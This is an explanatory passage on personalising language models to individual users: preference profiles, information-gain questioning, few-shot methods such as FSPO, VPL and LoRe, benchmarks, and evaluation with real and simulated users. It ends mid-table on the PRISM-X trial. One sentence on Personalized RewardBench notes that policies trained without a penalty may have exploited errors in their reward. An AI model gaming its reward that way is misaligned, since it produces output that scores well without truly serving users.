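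The held-back choices are too few to rule out luck. With five held-back choices and ten candidate prompts whose predictions were random and independent of one another, the best prompt would still get at least four right 87% of the time. A developer can reduce this problem by trying fewer candidates or asking the user for a few more choices.

### What a written profile gains and loses

The main advantage of a written profile is that the user can read and correct it. If the profile says "prefers informal language" and the user only wanted shorter answers, they can fix it in a few seconds, whereas the system might need to see several more of their choices to find the mistake. Gao and colleagues give this as a reason for storing preferences as text, though they did not test how well people make such corrections. Participants in the DITTO study had trouble turning their preferences into a prompt,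 but checking a draft profile may well be easier than writing one.

A profile also loses detail. From "prefers concise answers", a model can't tell how concise to be, or whether the preference applies to a legal question as well as a recipe. In the SynthesizeMe results, the larger model predicted people's preferences better from their choices than from a description based on those choices. Developers can keep both, with the profile for the user to inspect and the examples for the model to use as evidence.

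The risk of stereotyping is greatest when demographic facts take the place of evidence about the person. In the table above, demographic facts made no clear difference for either model. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* that adding personal detail can make predictions worse. They asked GPT-5 nano whether people in five demographic groups would click on an advertisement for jelly, and compared the totals with a real campaign. With only basic facts such as age, gender and income, the predictions were off by an average of 25 clicks per group per day. Adding the time, a personality and an occupation raised the average error to 38 clicks.

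The wording mattered about as much. All these prompts said that younger adults ignore advertisements more than older ones do. Changing "tend to show much stronger" to "exhibit significantly more" in that sentence raised the error from 25 to 35 for the prompt with the basic facts. When the researchers removed every reminder that most people ignore advertisements, the model given only demographic facts predicted clicks on 97% of views, compared with the true figure of 0.4%. The study covers one campaign and tests predictions of group averages, so it doesn't show how well demographics predict an individual's preferences. It does suggest that developers should test whether each detail in a profile helps.

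A system can also require evidence for the preferences it uses. *PersonaFactor* (2026) instructs a model to select the preferences relevant to the current request and support each one with something concrete from the user's history. The instructions also forbid abstract traits that the history doesn't clearly support. These rules would exclude "likes simple language because she is 70", but allow "asked for simpler language in three of her last five conversations".

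Even an accurate profile can make a response worse. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that had not seen the user's profile preferred responses written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. When the evaluator could see the profile, it still preferred those responses in 54.8%. This may be because most assistants wrote shorter responses when they had a profile, and those that shortened them more tended to do worse. Profiles also partly repeated what the conversation already showed. They were most useful when the right response depended on the user and the conversation had not yet revealed enough about that user.

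## Choosing which questions to ask the person

If the evidence doesn't settle a preference, such as whether a user wants brevity or informality, the system can ask. Each question takes the person's time, and a noisy yes-or-no answer provides well under one bit of information. A system that can ask only a few questions therefore needs to choose them well.

### Questions written by a language model

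The simplest method, generative elicitation, is to prompt a language model to interview the person. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and had it write the next question. They tested three formats:

- open questions, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether they like reading about health
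- invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine

The study had 388 participants and three tasks: predicting which articles someone would read, when they think it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text they would accept as email addresses. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others spent up to five minutes writing a prompt describing their preferences. On the article task, two more groups labelled real articles. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each one. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

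Generative elicitation beat the participants' own prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than prompts on all three tasks, although the difference on the bread task could be due to chance. Open questions clearly beat labelling on the article task. Only the invented examples were clearly better than asking nothing on the email address task. Each method had only 19 to 31 participants per task, which is too few to rank the formats reliably.

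Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so. Prompt writers must also anticipate the cases that will come up, and participants overestimated how well they had done this. On the article task, they rated their prompts' coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

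### Expected information gain

GPT-4 wrote these questions without calculating how much each answer would reveal. A probabilistic method starts with a list of hypotheses about the user and gives each one a probability. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, and scores each possible question by how much the answer should reduce it:

expected information gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

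The system asks the question with the highest score, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and repeats.

Suppose a user is equally likely to want short plain answers, short technical ones, long plain ones or long technical ones. The uncertainty is then 2 bits. If people answer wrongly 10% of the time, two possible first questions compare as follows:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Uncertainty after "yes" | Uncertainty after "no" | Expected gain |
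|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want short, plain answers?" | 30% | 1.21 bits | 1.75 bits | 0.41 bits |
| "Do you want short answers?" | 50% | 1.47 bits | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

A "yes" to the narrow question is very informative, but 70% of the time the answer is "no", which leaves three types almost equally likely. The broad question always leaves two likely types. Subtracting the uncertainty due to mistakes from the total uncertainty about the answer gives the same figures. For the narrow question, this is 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits.

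The difference matters more after a second question. If the system asks about length and then about technical language, it identifies the right type 81% of the time. If it starts with the narrow question and follows with the best second question, it succeeds only 63% of the time.

### Combining the calculation with a language model

The formula needs a list of hypotheses, candidate questions, and the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. Language models can supply much of this for tasks where nobody has collected data.

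Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested a way to choose questions on 150 simulated shopping tasks. In each task, the user wanted one of ten similar products. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions and judged which answers fitted each product's description. The algorithm then chose the question that would leave the least uncertainty, on average, about which product the user wanted.

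After three questions, this method found the right product more often than GPT-4 did after four questions of its own choosing, even when GPT-4 was prompted to reason first. Identifying one of ten equally likely products takes 3.3 bits of information, and three perfect yes-or-no answers can supply 3 bits, so little was left to learn by the fourth question. GPT-4 also simulated the users, which probably made their answers unusually consistent with its own reading of the descriptions. The method treats each answer as either compatible or incompatible with a product, so one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the right product.

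A list of products can serve as a set of hypotheses, but tastes in news are harder to list. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 name ten features of articles that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and rank them by importance. Their system, OPEN, represents uncertainty about a person's tastes with many imaginary users, each with their own set of feature weights. The weights vary most between users for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.

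Each question compares two options with two features each, which gives 990 possible questions. OPEN uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict how each imaginary user would answer, then picks the question with the highest expected gain. GPT-4 rewrites that question in plain language and writes an example article for each option. If one imaginary user scores the science option a point higher than the alternative, and another scores it a point lower, they would choose it with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the real person chooses it, the first imaginary user becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to the second.

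Handa and colleagues had about 40 people try each version of the system for five minutes, then choose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. They measured how much and how quickly the predictions of these choices improved. OPEN's questions worked better than comparisons that GPT-4 chose itself, and its weights predicted choices better than GPT-4 did when given the same answers. Results were much worse without GPT-4's wording, when people had to interpret the lists of features themselves.

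When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than comparisons but still worse than the full OPEN system. OPEN can't use answers to open questions, so it loses some of the advantage of asking them.

Participants also ranked the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. A ranking can't show whether someone likes science slightly more than politics or ten times as much, and most articles involve trade-offs between features.

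### Training a model to ask

Calculating the gain of every question takes a lot of computation, so developers may prefer to train a model to ask good questions directly. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) created training data from profiles of film viewers that a language model had written from their ratings. A larger model, Gemini 2.0, ordered the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote questions that would reveal them. The researchers then removed the facts step by step, starting with the most specific. Each step produced a training example consisting of a partial profile and the question that should come next.

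They trained Gemma 7B on these examples and had it interview simulated users, with a limit of ten questions. The profile it built from the answers was closer to the original than the untrained model's. ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, rose from 0.40 to 0.68. The trained model usually asked about genre and decade before directors, and left details such as special effects until last.

Keeping earlier questions in the profile along with the answers helped the trained model avoid repeating questions. The untrained model also repeated fewer questions, but its new ones were poor and its results got worse.

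The training rewards recovering the whole profile, including facts that wouldn't change a recommendation. For example, learning a viewer's favourite director may not change the recommendations once the system knows their favourite genre and decade. No real viewers took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would find the questions easy to answer or get better recommendations.

### Asking during normal use

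Some chat assistants occasionally show a user two responses and ask which is better. The user knows what they wanted but has little reason to read both responses carefully. Developers also can't easily insert test questions with known answers, because users write the prompts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two responses from models of unequal quality. Careful users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless ones should choose each model about half the time:

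P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often fully attentive users prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user clicking at random should choose it in 25. The method alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. It also needs independent information about μ, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 chooses the stronger model as often as a mostly inattentive user with μ = 1. To get it, Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons.

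The researchers simulated 400 users with 50 labels each. A reward model made the careful choices, and the rest were random. They then trained a model with DPO, either on all the labels or on those left after removing the fifth of users who seemed least attentive. The table gives win rates against the starting model. In the last column, they selected users by their true attentiveness.

| μ | All users | Estimated attentiveness | True attentiveness |
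|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The method can't identify careless users when the models are equally good. It also needs many labels per user, which public data such as LM Arena's lack. It may also remove people with unusual tastes. If the stronger model writes longer responses, a careful user who likes short ones may choose that model only half the time and look careless. This makes the method better suited to learning pooled preferences than to personalisation.

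A system can also choose which two responses to show. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids comparisons already settled by a user's earlier choices. An automatic evaluator scores responses for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning, so each choice shows which trade-offs the user accepts.

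Suppose a user values both correctness and conciseness, and chose a response that was 2 points more correct but 1 point less concise than the alternative. One point of conciseness is then worth at most 2 points of correctness to them. They should also accept a gain of 3 points in correctness for the same loss of conciseness, so there is no need to ask. Whether they would accept a gain of only 1 point for that loss is still uncertain. The method generates eight responses, discards any that another response beats under every weighting still possible, and asks about the pair on which the remaining weightings disagree most.

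With the same number of questions, this method produced slightly better models than earlier methods did. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate was 60.7%, compared with 59.4% for the best alternative. Without the filtering or the choice of uncertain trade-offs, the win rate fell to about 59%. However, the "user" was the language model Kimi K3, which also wrote the scoring rubrics. With three other models as users, the lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points. The method also ignores a new choice that strongly contradicts every weighting it has not ruled out, so it may be slow to detect when a real person changes their mind.

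### When answers mislead the system

People don't have a settled answer to every question. If someone has never thought about technical language, they might answer wrongly 30% of the time instead of 10%. The expected information gain from an even split then falls from 0.53 bits to 0.12. A system that still assumes a 10% error rate will ask the question anyway and become 90% sure of the answer when it should be 70% sure.

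One remedy for arbitrary answers is to let people say they don't mind. The prompt for a comparison system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instructs the model to leave a preference out of the profile if the user has no strong view on it. The system should also avoid asking again, since a second answer could be just as arbitrary.

Wording can influence answers even when the preference is real. Li and colleagues compared how often people said yes to each test case after talking to GPT-4 and after writing a prompt. They found no shift, but a comparison of group averages would miss individual changes that cancel out. Yes-or-no questions may also encourage people to agree, and a choice between "brief" and "detailed" doesn't let someone say they want brief recipes but detailed legal advice. Developers can test for wording effects by reversing the question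 or reordering the options for a random half of users.

Fatigue is harder to assess because Li and colleagues and Handa and colleagues both ended their sessions after five minutes. Some of Handa's participants complained that GPT-4 kept asking the same open question. If tiredness or annoyance doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%, a question that splits the possibilities evenly provides 0.28 bits, about half as much as at 10%. So it makes sense to ask the most useful questions first and to make each one quick to answer.

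The most serious problem is a list of hypotheses that doesn't include what the person wants. Suppose a user cares only about links to sources, and answers the questions about length and technical language at random. Whatever the answers are, the system then assigns 81% probability to one of its four types. Adding a "none of these" hypothesis doesn't help immediately. If this hypothesis starts at 20% probability and treats all answers as equally likely, it stays at 20% after both questions, because every pair of answers is as likely under it as under the four types combined.

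A third question that checks the first two can reveal the problem. If the user has said "short" and "plain", the system can ask whether they want short, plain answers. A "no" raises the probability of "none of these" to 33%, and a "yes" lowers it to 14%. An open question may work faster, since the user can mention sources.

*GUIDE* (2026) builds on OPEN but argues that features invented by a language model may not predict real decisions. It instead learns features from data about the actual options, such as the fees and risks of investment portfolios. These features cover differences between the available options but could still miss a concern that the data doesn't record.

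### When to stop asking

A system should stop asking questions when another one is unlikely to improve the result enough to justify the effort. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models this as a trade-off between how many questions the user answers and how closely the output matches their preferences.

In the example with four types, guessing is right 25% of the time. The first question raises accuracy to 45% and the second to 81%. A third question, which checks the most likely type, doesn't improve accuracy by itself, because even a "no" only makes other types equally likely. But the system can stop if the answer is "yes", which happens 75% of the time and makes its guess 97% likely to be right. If the answer is "no", it can ask a fourth question to break the tie. This plan raises overall accuracy to 87% for an average of 1.25 extra questions, or about 5 percentage points per question. A system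 that considers only the next question's effect on accuracy would stop after two questions and miss this gain. The extra questions might be worthwhile for a setting that the assistant will use for months, but not for a single recipe that the user can easily ask it to shorten.

*VISTA* (2026), a method that infers values from survey answers, instead stops when the best remaining question's expected information gain falls below a set fraction of the best first question's. With a threshold of one half, the example system would ask the checking question, because its expected gain is 0.35 bits, compared with 0.53 for the first question. After a "yes", the best remaining question has an expected gain of only 0.06 bits, so the system would stop.

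*VISTA* also measures how much an answer would reveal about the responses it needs to predict, rather than about the user in general, which avoids informative but irrelevant questions. If someone asks for the time in Tokyo, all four types of user would want nearly the same answer, so the assistant should give it without asking a question first.

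## Training a model to adapt to new users

A system that questions each new person from scratch has to rely on a language model's assumptions about how people differ. A developer with preference labels from many people can instead train a model on how those people differ, so that each answer from a new person reveals more about their preferences. Researchers call this meta-learning, which means training a model on many small learning problems until it can solve a new one from a few examples.

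### Each user as a task

Singh and colleagues apply this idea in few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), where each user is a separate learning problem. The training data must show which labels came from the same person, but need no other facts about them. Each training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a user at random.
2. It draws a few of that user's labelled pairs, usually four or eight, and puts them in the prompt as examples.
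3. It draws another pair from the same user and adds only the question to the prompt.
4. It updates the model to make the response this user chose more likely and the one they rejected less likely.

If the pair in step 3 were also among the examples, the model could simply copy the answer. With a held-out pair, it has to work out what the examples reveal about the person. The training minimises the average, over users and held-out pairs, of

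L = (h − 1/(2β))²

h = log(new / old probability of the chosen response) − log(new / old probability of the rejected response)

This is the IPO loss described earlier, because β × h is the gap in implicit reward and its target is half a point. FSPO adds the user's examples to the prompt when the model calculates these probabilities. If β is 0.1, the target for h is 5, so the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. DPO's loss gave nearly the same results.

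A new user labels a few pairs, and the system places them in the prompt before each request, without changing the model's weights.

Singh and colleagues also tested a version that first writes a description of the user from the examples. The model then answers with both the examples and the description in its prompt. To train the model to write these descriptions, the researchers compared its attempts and rewarded the one closer in meaning to the user's true description, which they had because they invented the users.

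In one example, the true description is of a 53-year-old travel blogger who loves spontaneous adventures and values long-term financial security. The model inferred a person who puts human connection, nature and personal growth ahead of technology and wealth. This captures some of her values but misses the travelling and the blog, and adds a concern for the environment.

### Inventing the training users

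Singh and colleagues found no public dataset with enough suitable preferences from real people, so they had language models invent the users, write the responses and label the pairs. Their largest dataset has 1,500 users, with 30 for each combination of age group, gender and region. Each user began as a short description based on those three traits.

At first, the responses to each question were too similar. When the researchers sampled ten responses per question from one small model, the average similarity in meaning was 0.94, where 1 means identical. They therefore had the model list different viewpoints and write a response for each. For a question about a weekend in San Francisco, the viewpoints might be visiting museums, going on a hike and having a ten-course dinner. Using different viewpoints lowered the similarity to 0.78, and using several models lowered it to 0.71.

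The labels were also unstable, because a short description doesn't settle most choices. If it omits diet, the labelling model might prefer a vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another. The researchers had a model such as GPT-4o go through each user's pairs. When the description didn't settle a choice, the model picked a response at random and added a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice next time. They then relabelled all the pairs with the finished description, showing each pair in both orders and dropping those where the choice changed.

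This refinement cut the average entropy of a label from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and a coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats. An entropy of 0.64 nats corresponds to repeated labelling giving the same answer about two thirds of the time, and 0.13 nats to about 97% of the time.

Real people are much less consistent. Two independent labels that are each 97% reliable would agree 94% of the time, whereas participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study repeated their choices 68% of the time. A model trained on users who are 97% reliable may give too much weight to one careless answer from a real person.

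Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices also make users less stereotypical, since the added details don't depend on what the model expects of, say, an elderly woman. But real people's tastes are correlated in ways that random choices don't reproduce, and few-shot learning depends on those correlations. The researchers partly address this by regenerating the data if users disagree too much. This ensures that users' preferences overlap, but they may not overlap in the way real people's do.

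### Results on invented users

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and tested it on new users and new questions from the 1,500-user dataset. The table shows the trained model's win rates against the same model before training.

| Method | Information about the user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the untrained model | Labelled examples | 63.2% |
| Training only on preferred responses | Labelled examples | 62.8% |
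| Plain IPO on pooled labels | None | 72.4% |
| FSPO | Labelled examples | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | Labelled examples and inferred description | 90.3% |
| Prompting the untrained model | True description | 90.9% |

FSPO clearly did better than prompting with the same examples. But plain IPO, which doesn't personalise, gained 22.4 points over the untrained model, about two thirds of FSPO's 32.6-point gain. One likely reason for IPO's gain is that the judge used the same procedure that had labelled the training data, including the user's true description. Any model trained on those labels could learn what this judge tends to rate highly, while a prompted model could not.

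FSPO's win rate rose with the number of examples, from 65.7% with one to 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four. It needed more than four examples to beat plain IPO, even though these users were far more consistent than people are. Training on a quarter of the data lowered the win rate with eight examples to 69.5%.

FSPO improved less on prompting when there was little to infer about each user. In a test where each user had one of five education levels, prompting won 92.4% of comparisons and FSPO won 97.8%. When users had different levels of expertise in different subjects, prompting won 81.4% and FSPO won 91.8%. FSPO also worked for new combinations of familiar traits. After training on users who wanted film reviews that were concise, verbose, positive or negative, it won 73.6% of comparisons for users who wanted two of these at once, such as concise and negative. Adding the written description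 raised this to 84.6%.

### What the human study shows

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person labelled a short set of pairs, which served as examples, and then compared FSPO's responses with a baseline's on 11 new questions. FSPO won 68% of comparisons against the untrained model and 72% against a model fine-tuned on varied responses from the synthetic dataset.

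The researchers report a p-value of about 6 in a billion, but their test treats every judgement as independent. Judgements by the same person are usually correlated, since someone who likes FSPO's style will tend to choose it repeatedly. If the correlation is 0.2, the formula for judges who share errors makes a person's 11 judgements equivalent to 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.2) = 3.7 independent ones. If half the participants saw each baseline, each win rate is then based on the equivalent of about 92 independent judgements. The 95% interval for the 68% result would run from about 59% to 78%, so people probably did prefer FSPO to the untrained model.

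It is much less certain that participants preferred FSPO's responses because they were personalised. The study did not compare FSPO with plain IPO or few-shot prompting. On invented users, plain IPO beat the untrained model in 72% of comparisons without any information about the user, so a model with no personalisation might have matched FSPO's 68% with real people. Giving some participants responses based on another person's examples would have tested whether personalisation mattered. In the PRISM-X trial, which included a pooled baseline, personalisation added only a little.

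The questions were also well suited to personalisation because they asked for recommendations that depend on taste, such as what to do at the weekend. Singh and colleagues avoided questions about values and matched the responses for length, formatting and number of viewpoints. This matching helps to isolate differences in content, but users who mainly want shorter answers or bullet points could not express that preference. The researchers describe the study as preliminary.

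### Other ways to represent a user

FSPO represents a user by their labelled pairs. Other methods compress a user's preferences into a small set of numbers, which the system has to estimate for each new user.

| Method | What represents the user | What a new user requires |
|---|---|---|
| FSPO | Labelled pairs in the prompt | A few labels, no training |
| GPO | A group's example answers, read by an attention network | A few answers from the group, no training |
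| VPL | A vector inferred from labelled pairs | A few labels, no training |
| PAL | Weights on shared prototypes | A few labels, then fitting the weights |
| LoRe | Weights on shared reward functions | A few labels, then fitting the weights |
| P-DPO | Learned vectors placed before the prompt | Generic vectors, or labels and further training |

Group preference optimisation (GPO), which Zhao, Dang and Grover introduced in 2023, predicts a group's answers to survey questions. A separate network takes some questions and the group's known answers as input, and uses attention to weight them by their relevance to a new question. Like FSPO, it trains on many groups so that it can make predictions for a new one. However, it predicts choices between fixed options, and Singh and colleagues note that nobody had validated it on open-ended responses.

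Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced VPL, which infers a vector z from a user's labelled pairs. A few pairs never determine z exactly, so an encoder network outputs a probability distribution over possible values. The reward model then scores each response using both the response and a sample of z. Training maximises

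average of log P(chosen preferred to rejected, given z) − distance between the distribution of z and a fixed prior

The distance, again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the encoder from placing each training user at an isolated point, which would leave the reward model without useful scores for users between those points. The system can also use the distribution to measure its remaining uncertainty and choose questions by expected information gain. In simulated navigation, choosing questions this way halved the number needed for the same performance.

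Poddar and colleagues had to correct for differences in the scale of users' scores. Comparisons between responses constrain this scale only loosely, so one user's scores might range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 50. A policy trained for both would learn mostly from the user with larger scores. To prevent this, they replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

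The language experiments with VPL used only two to four types of invented user. With two types, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, VPL predicted 75% of choices correctly, and a pooled reward model predicted 50%. The pooled model could hardly do better than chance because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the two types agreed. With four types, VPL's accuracy fell to 61%, against 53% for the pooled model. In Singh and colleagues' test with 1,500 invented users, VPL's win rate was 67.3%, lower than plain IPO's.

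PAL, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2024, assumes that each user has an ideal response and prefers whatever comes closest to it. Responses are points in a learned space, and a user's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes shared by all users, such as 70% one prototype and 30% another. Because the original version stores separate weights for each training user, a new user needs new weights.

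Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use weights in a simpler way. Their model learns B basic reward functions from many users and gives each user a weighted average of them:

reward for user i = wᵢ₁R₁(response) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(response)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. Suppose there are two basic rewards, for depth and brevity. Response X scores 2 for depth and −1 for brevity, while Y scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives X a reward of 1.1 and Y 0.3, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose X 69% of the time. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the rewards are −0.4 and 0.8, and the prediction falls to 23%. In practice, the learned rewards don't come with names such as "depth".

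During training, the system fits the basic rewards and all the users' weights together. For a new user, it keeps the basic rewards fixed and finds the weights that make that user's recorded choices most probable. It estimates only B − 1 numbers, so a few labels can be enough. But if none of the basic rewards depends on links to sources, no weights can represent a user who cares only about such links.

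Bose and colleagues compared the methods on real annotators, using the same frozen response embeddings. The table shows how accurately each method predicted their choices. New PRISM users supplied an average of 3.9 labelled pairs, and new annotators of Reddit summaries supplied 50.

| Method | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users | Reddit, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.0% | 61.0% | 64.3% |
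| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

VPL and PAL did slightly worse than the pooled model for new users in both datasets, so success on training users is a poor guide to how well a method adapts. They also gained little from extra labels. Bose and colleagues found that their user vectors hardly changed with more examples, whereas LoRe's accuracy kept rising.

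LoRe's 10-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large given that it used fewer than four answers per person. At a 20% error rate, each person's answers would carry about 1.1 bits in total. On Reddit, it gained only 2.4 points with 50 answers per person, though the basic rewards there came from just 20 annotators. Singh and colleagues report an even larger gain on PRISM, 82.8% for FSPO against 61.7% for pooled IPO, but give few details of the test. Both results need independent replication.

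LoRe's clearest lead over a pooled model, 93% to 86% accuracy, came from simulated users whose preferences were weighted averages of ten reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes. All these accuracies measure how well a model predicts preferences among existing responses. Bose and colleagues did not test whether people liked the responses a LoRe-guided model would write.

Personalised DPO (P-DPO), from Li, Lipton and Leqi in 2024, is the method that the PRISM-X trial tested. It puts each user's learned vectors, often called soft tokens, at the start of the policy's prompt. Training combines two uses of the DPO loss:

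loss = α × (DPO loss with this user's vectors) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with generic vectors)

If α is 1, training does not use the generic vectors. Lower values make the model better at serving people it has no data on. A new user starts with the generic vectors, so the responses reflect pooled preferences. To personalise the responses, the developer would have to train new vectors on that person's labels. The PRISM-X trial doesn't show how well this extra training works, because its participants had already supplied the training labels.

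### A benchmark for personalised reward models

These studies use different users and different pairs, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested many reward models on the same 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question came with criteria based on what the user said they needed. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met these criteria and another that avoided them, and the reward model had to pick the one that met them.

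The table shows accuracy for some general reward models and for models fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| InternLM2 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Llama, plain Bradley–Terry | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama, GPO | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| Llama, VPL | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
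| Llama, SynthesizeMe | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama, PAL | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

The best result, 75.94%, is Gemini's score on lifestyle questions. The personalised models did worse than all three general models, and PAL did no better than guessing. GPO and VPL beat the plain Llama model by 6 to 10 points in two of the three subjects. However, with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the plain model scored 69–71% and beat every personalised method in every subject, so the choice of base model mattered more than the method of personalisation.

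These scores are little evidence of how well the methods learn from a few labels. The main test left out the user's profile (their past questions and the details they gave with each one), so a general model could succeed only when the user's criteria matched what most people would want. Ma and colleagues say the models beat chance because of this overlap. In one case, the criteria included talking to a supervisor about a problem at work, which is good advice for almost anyone.

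The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it provides no labelled pairs from the person being served and is a zero-shot test in the sense used here. VPL and PAL normally learn from a person's own choices, so the researchers had to adapt them. In PAL, for example, they replaced the fitted weights with a network that predicts weights from a text about the user. PAL's poor result may reflect this change more than the original method. A fair few-shot test would need several labelled pairs from each user, with others held back for testing.

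Gemini's lead is difficult to interpret because Gemini also wrote both responses in each pair. A general preference for its own style wouldn't favour either response, but it may be unusually good at recognising a response that it wrote to avoid certain criteria. Ma and colleagues checked for stylistic clues by having another model paraphrase all the responses. The accuracy of six general reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, but the check did not include Gemini.

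The chosen response in each pair also tended to be better in general, not just a better fit for the user. Human raters gave the chosen responses 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, compared with 4.3 to 4.7 for the rejected ones. The difference in meeting the personal criteria was much larger, about 4.9 against 1.5, but a model could still get some pairs right by picking the better response overall.

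Ma and colleagues argue that the benchmark predicts which reward models will produce good policies. They used six general reward models to select the best of 16 responses and to train a small policy, then compared the resulting rankings with the benchmark's. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, higher than for two earlier personalised benchmarks. With only six models, though, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2 1.8B, produced the second-best results in both tests. They also trained the policies without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so some policies may have exploited errors in the reward.

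### Adding a user's history

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues gave the general reward models a profile of ten relevant items from the user's history, and accuracy fell. They think this happened because these models learned to score a response to a single prompt and can't easily infer what old questions imply about a new one.

The researchers then trained a second model, called a planner, to turn the history and the current question into a list of likely criteria. Giving the reward models this list instead of the raw history recovered the lost accuracy and often made them more accurate than they were with no profile. FSPO's written description is similar, but the planner's criteria are specific to the current question. A new user needs to supply only a history, but the planner is not a low-data method because it was trained on about 24,000 questions for which the true criteria were known.

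Fine-tuning reward models on profiles helped more often with the larger model. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, adding a profile helped in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject, by up to 7.4 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it helped in only 5 of 15, and PAL lost up to 6.5 points. A developer should therefore test a model with and without profiles before collecting users' histories.

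When Gemini received the true criteria, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. A high score was expected because Gemini had used the same criteria to write the responses, but the result suggests that applying the criteria is much easier than inferring them from old questions. When a person's history is only loosely related to their request, asking them what they need may work better than building a more elaborate model of their past.

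## Testing the result on real and simulated users

A model can predict a person's stored choices well and still write responses that the person doesn't like. The direct test is to show people the model's responses and ask which they prefer. This is slow and expensive, so many researchers instead use simulated users, language models told to answer as a described person would. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from ACL 2025, a large conference on language processing. Eighteen used simulated users, 17 used language models as judges, and only two ran studies with real end users.

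### What a sound test needs

The participants should be the people whose preferences the model learned, because others can judge whether a response is clear but not whether it suits those people. Participants should write their own prompts and see the responses in random order, without being told which system wrote each one.

The test also needs at least two baselines: a generic model without the new preference data, to show whether the training helped at all, and a model trained on everyone's pooled labels, to show whether fitting the individual added anything. The human study of FSPO lacked both the pooled-label baseline and a stricter control, in which some participants receive responses written for someone else.

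Researchers should also record the length of every response and estimate how much of a model's lead remains at equal length.

People's inconsistency also limits how well any system can predict them. Researchers can estimate this self-consistency ceiling by asking the same question again later, or in two different ways, and comparing the answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans completed the same 17 tasks twice. Researchers can use such data to compare a simulated person's errors with how the real person's answers changed.

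### The PRISM-X trial

PRISM-X, by Kirk and colleagues, meets most of these conditions. In September 2025, the researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated model responses for the PRISM dataset in 2023. Each participant compared four models.

| Model | Training on PRISM labels | Information about the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | None |
| Pooled tuning | Everyone's labels | None |
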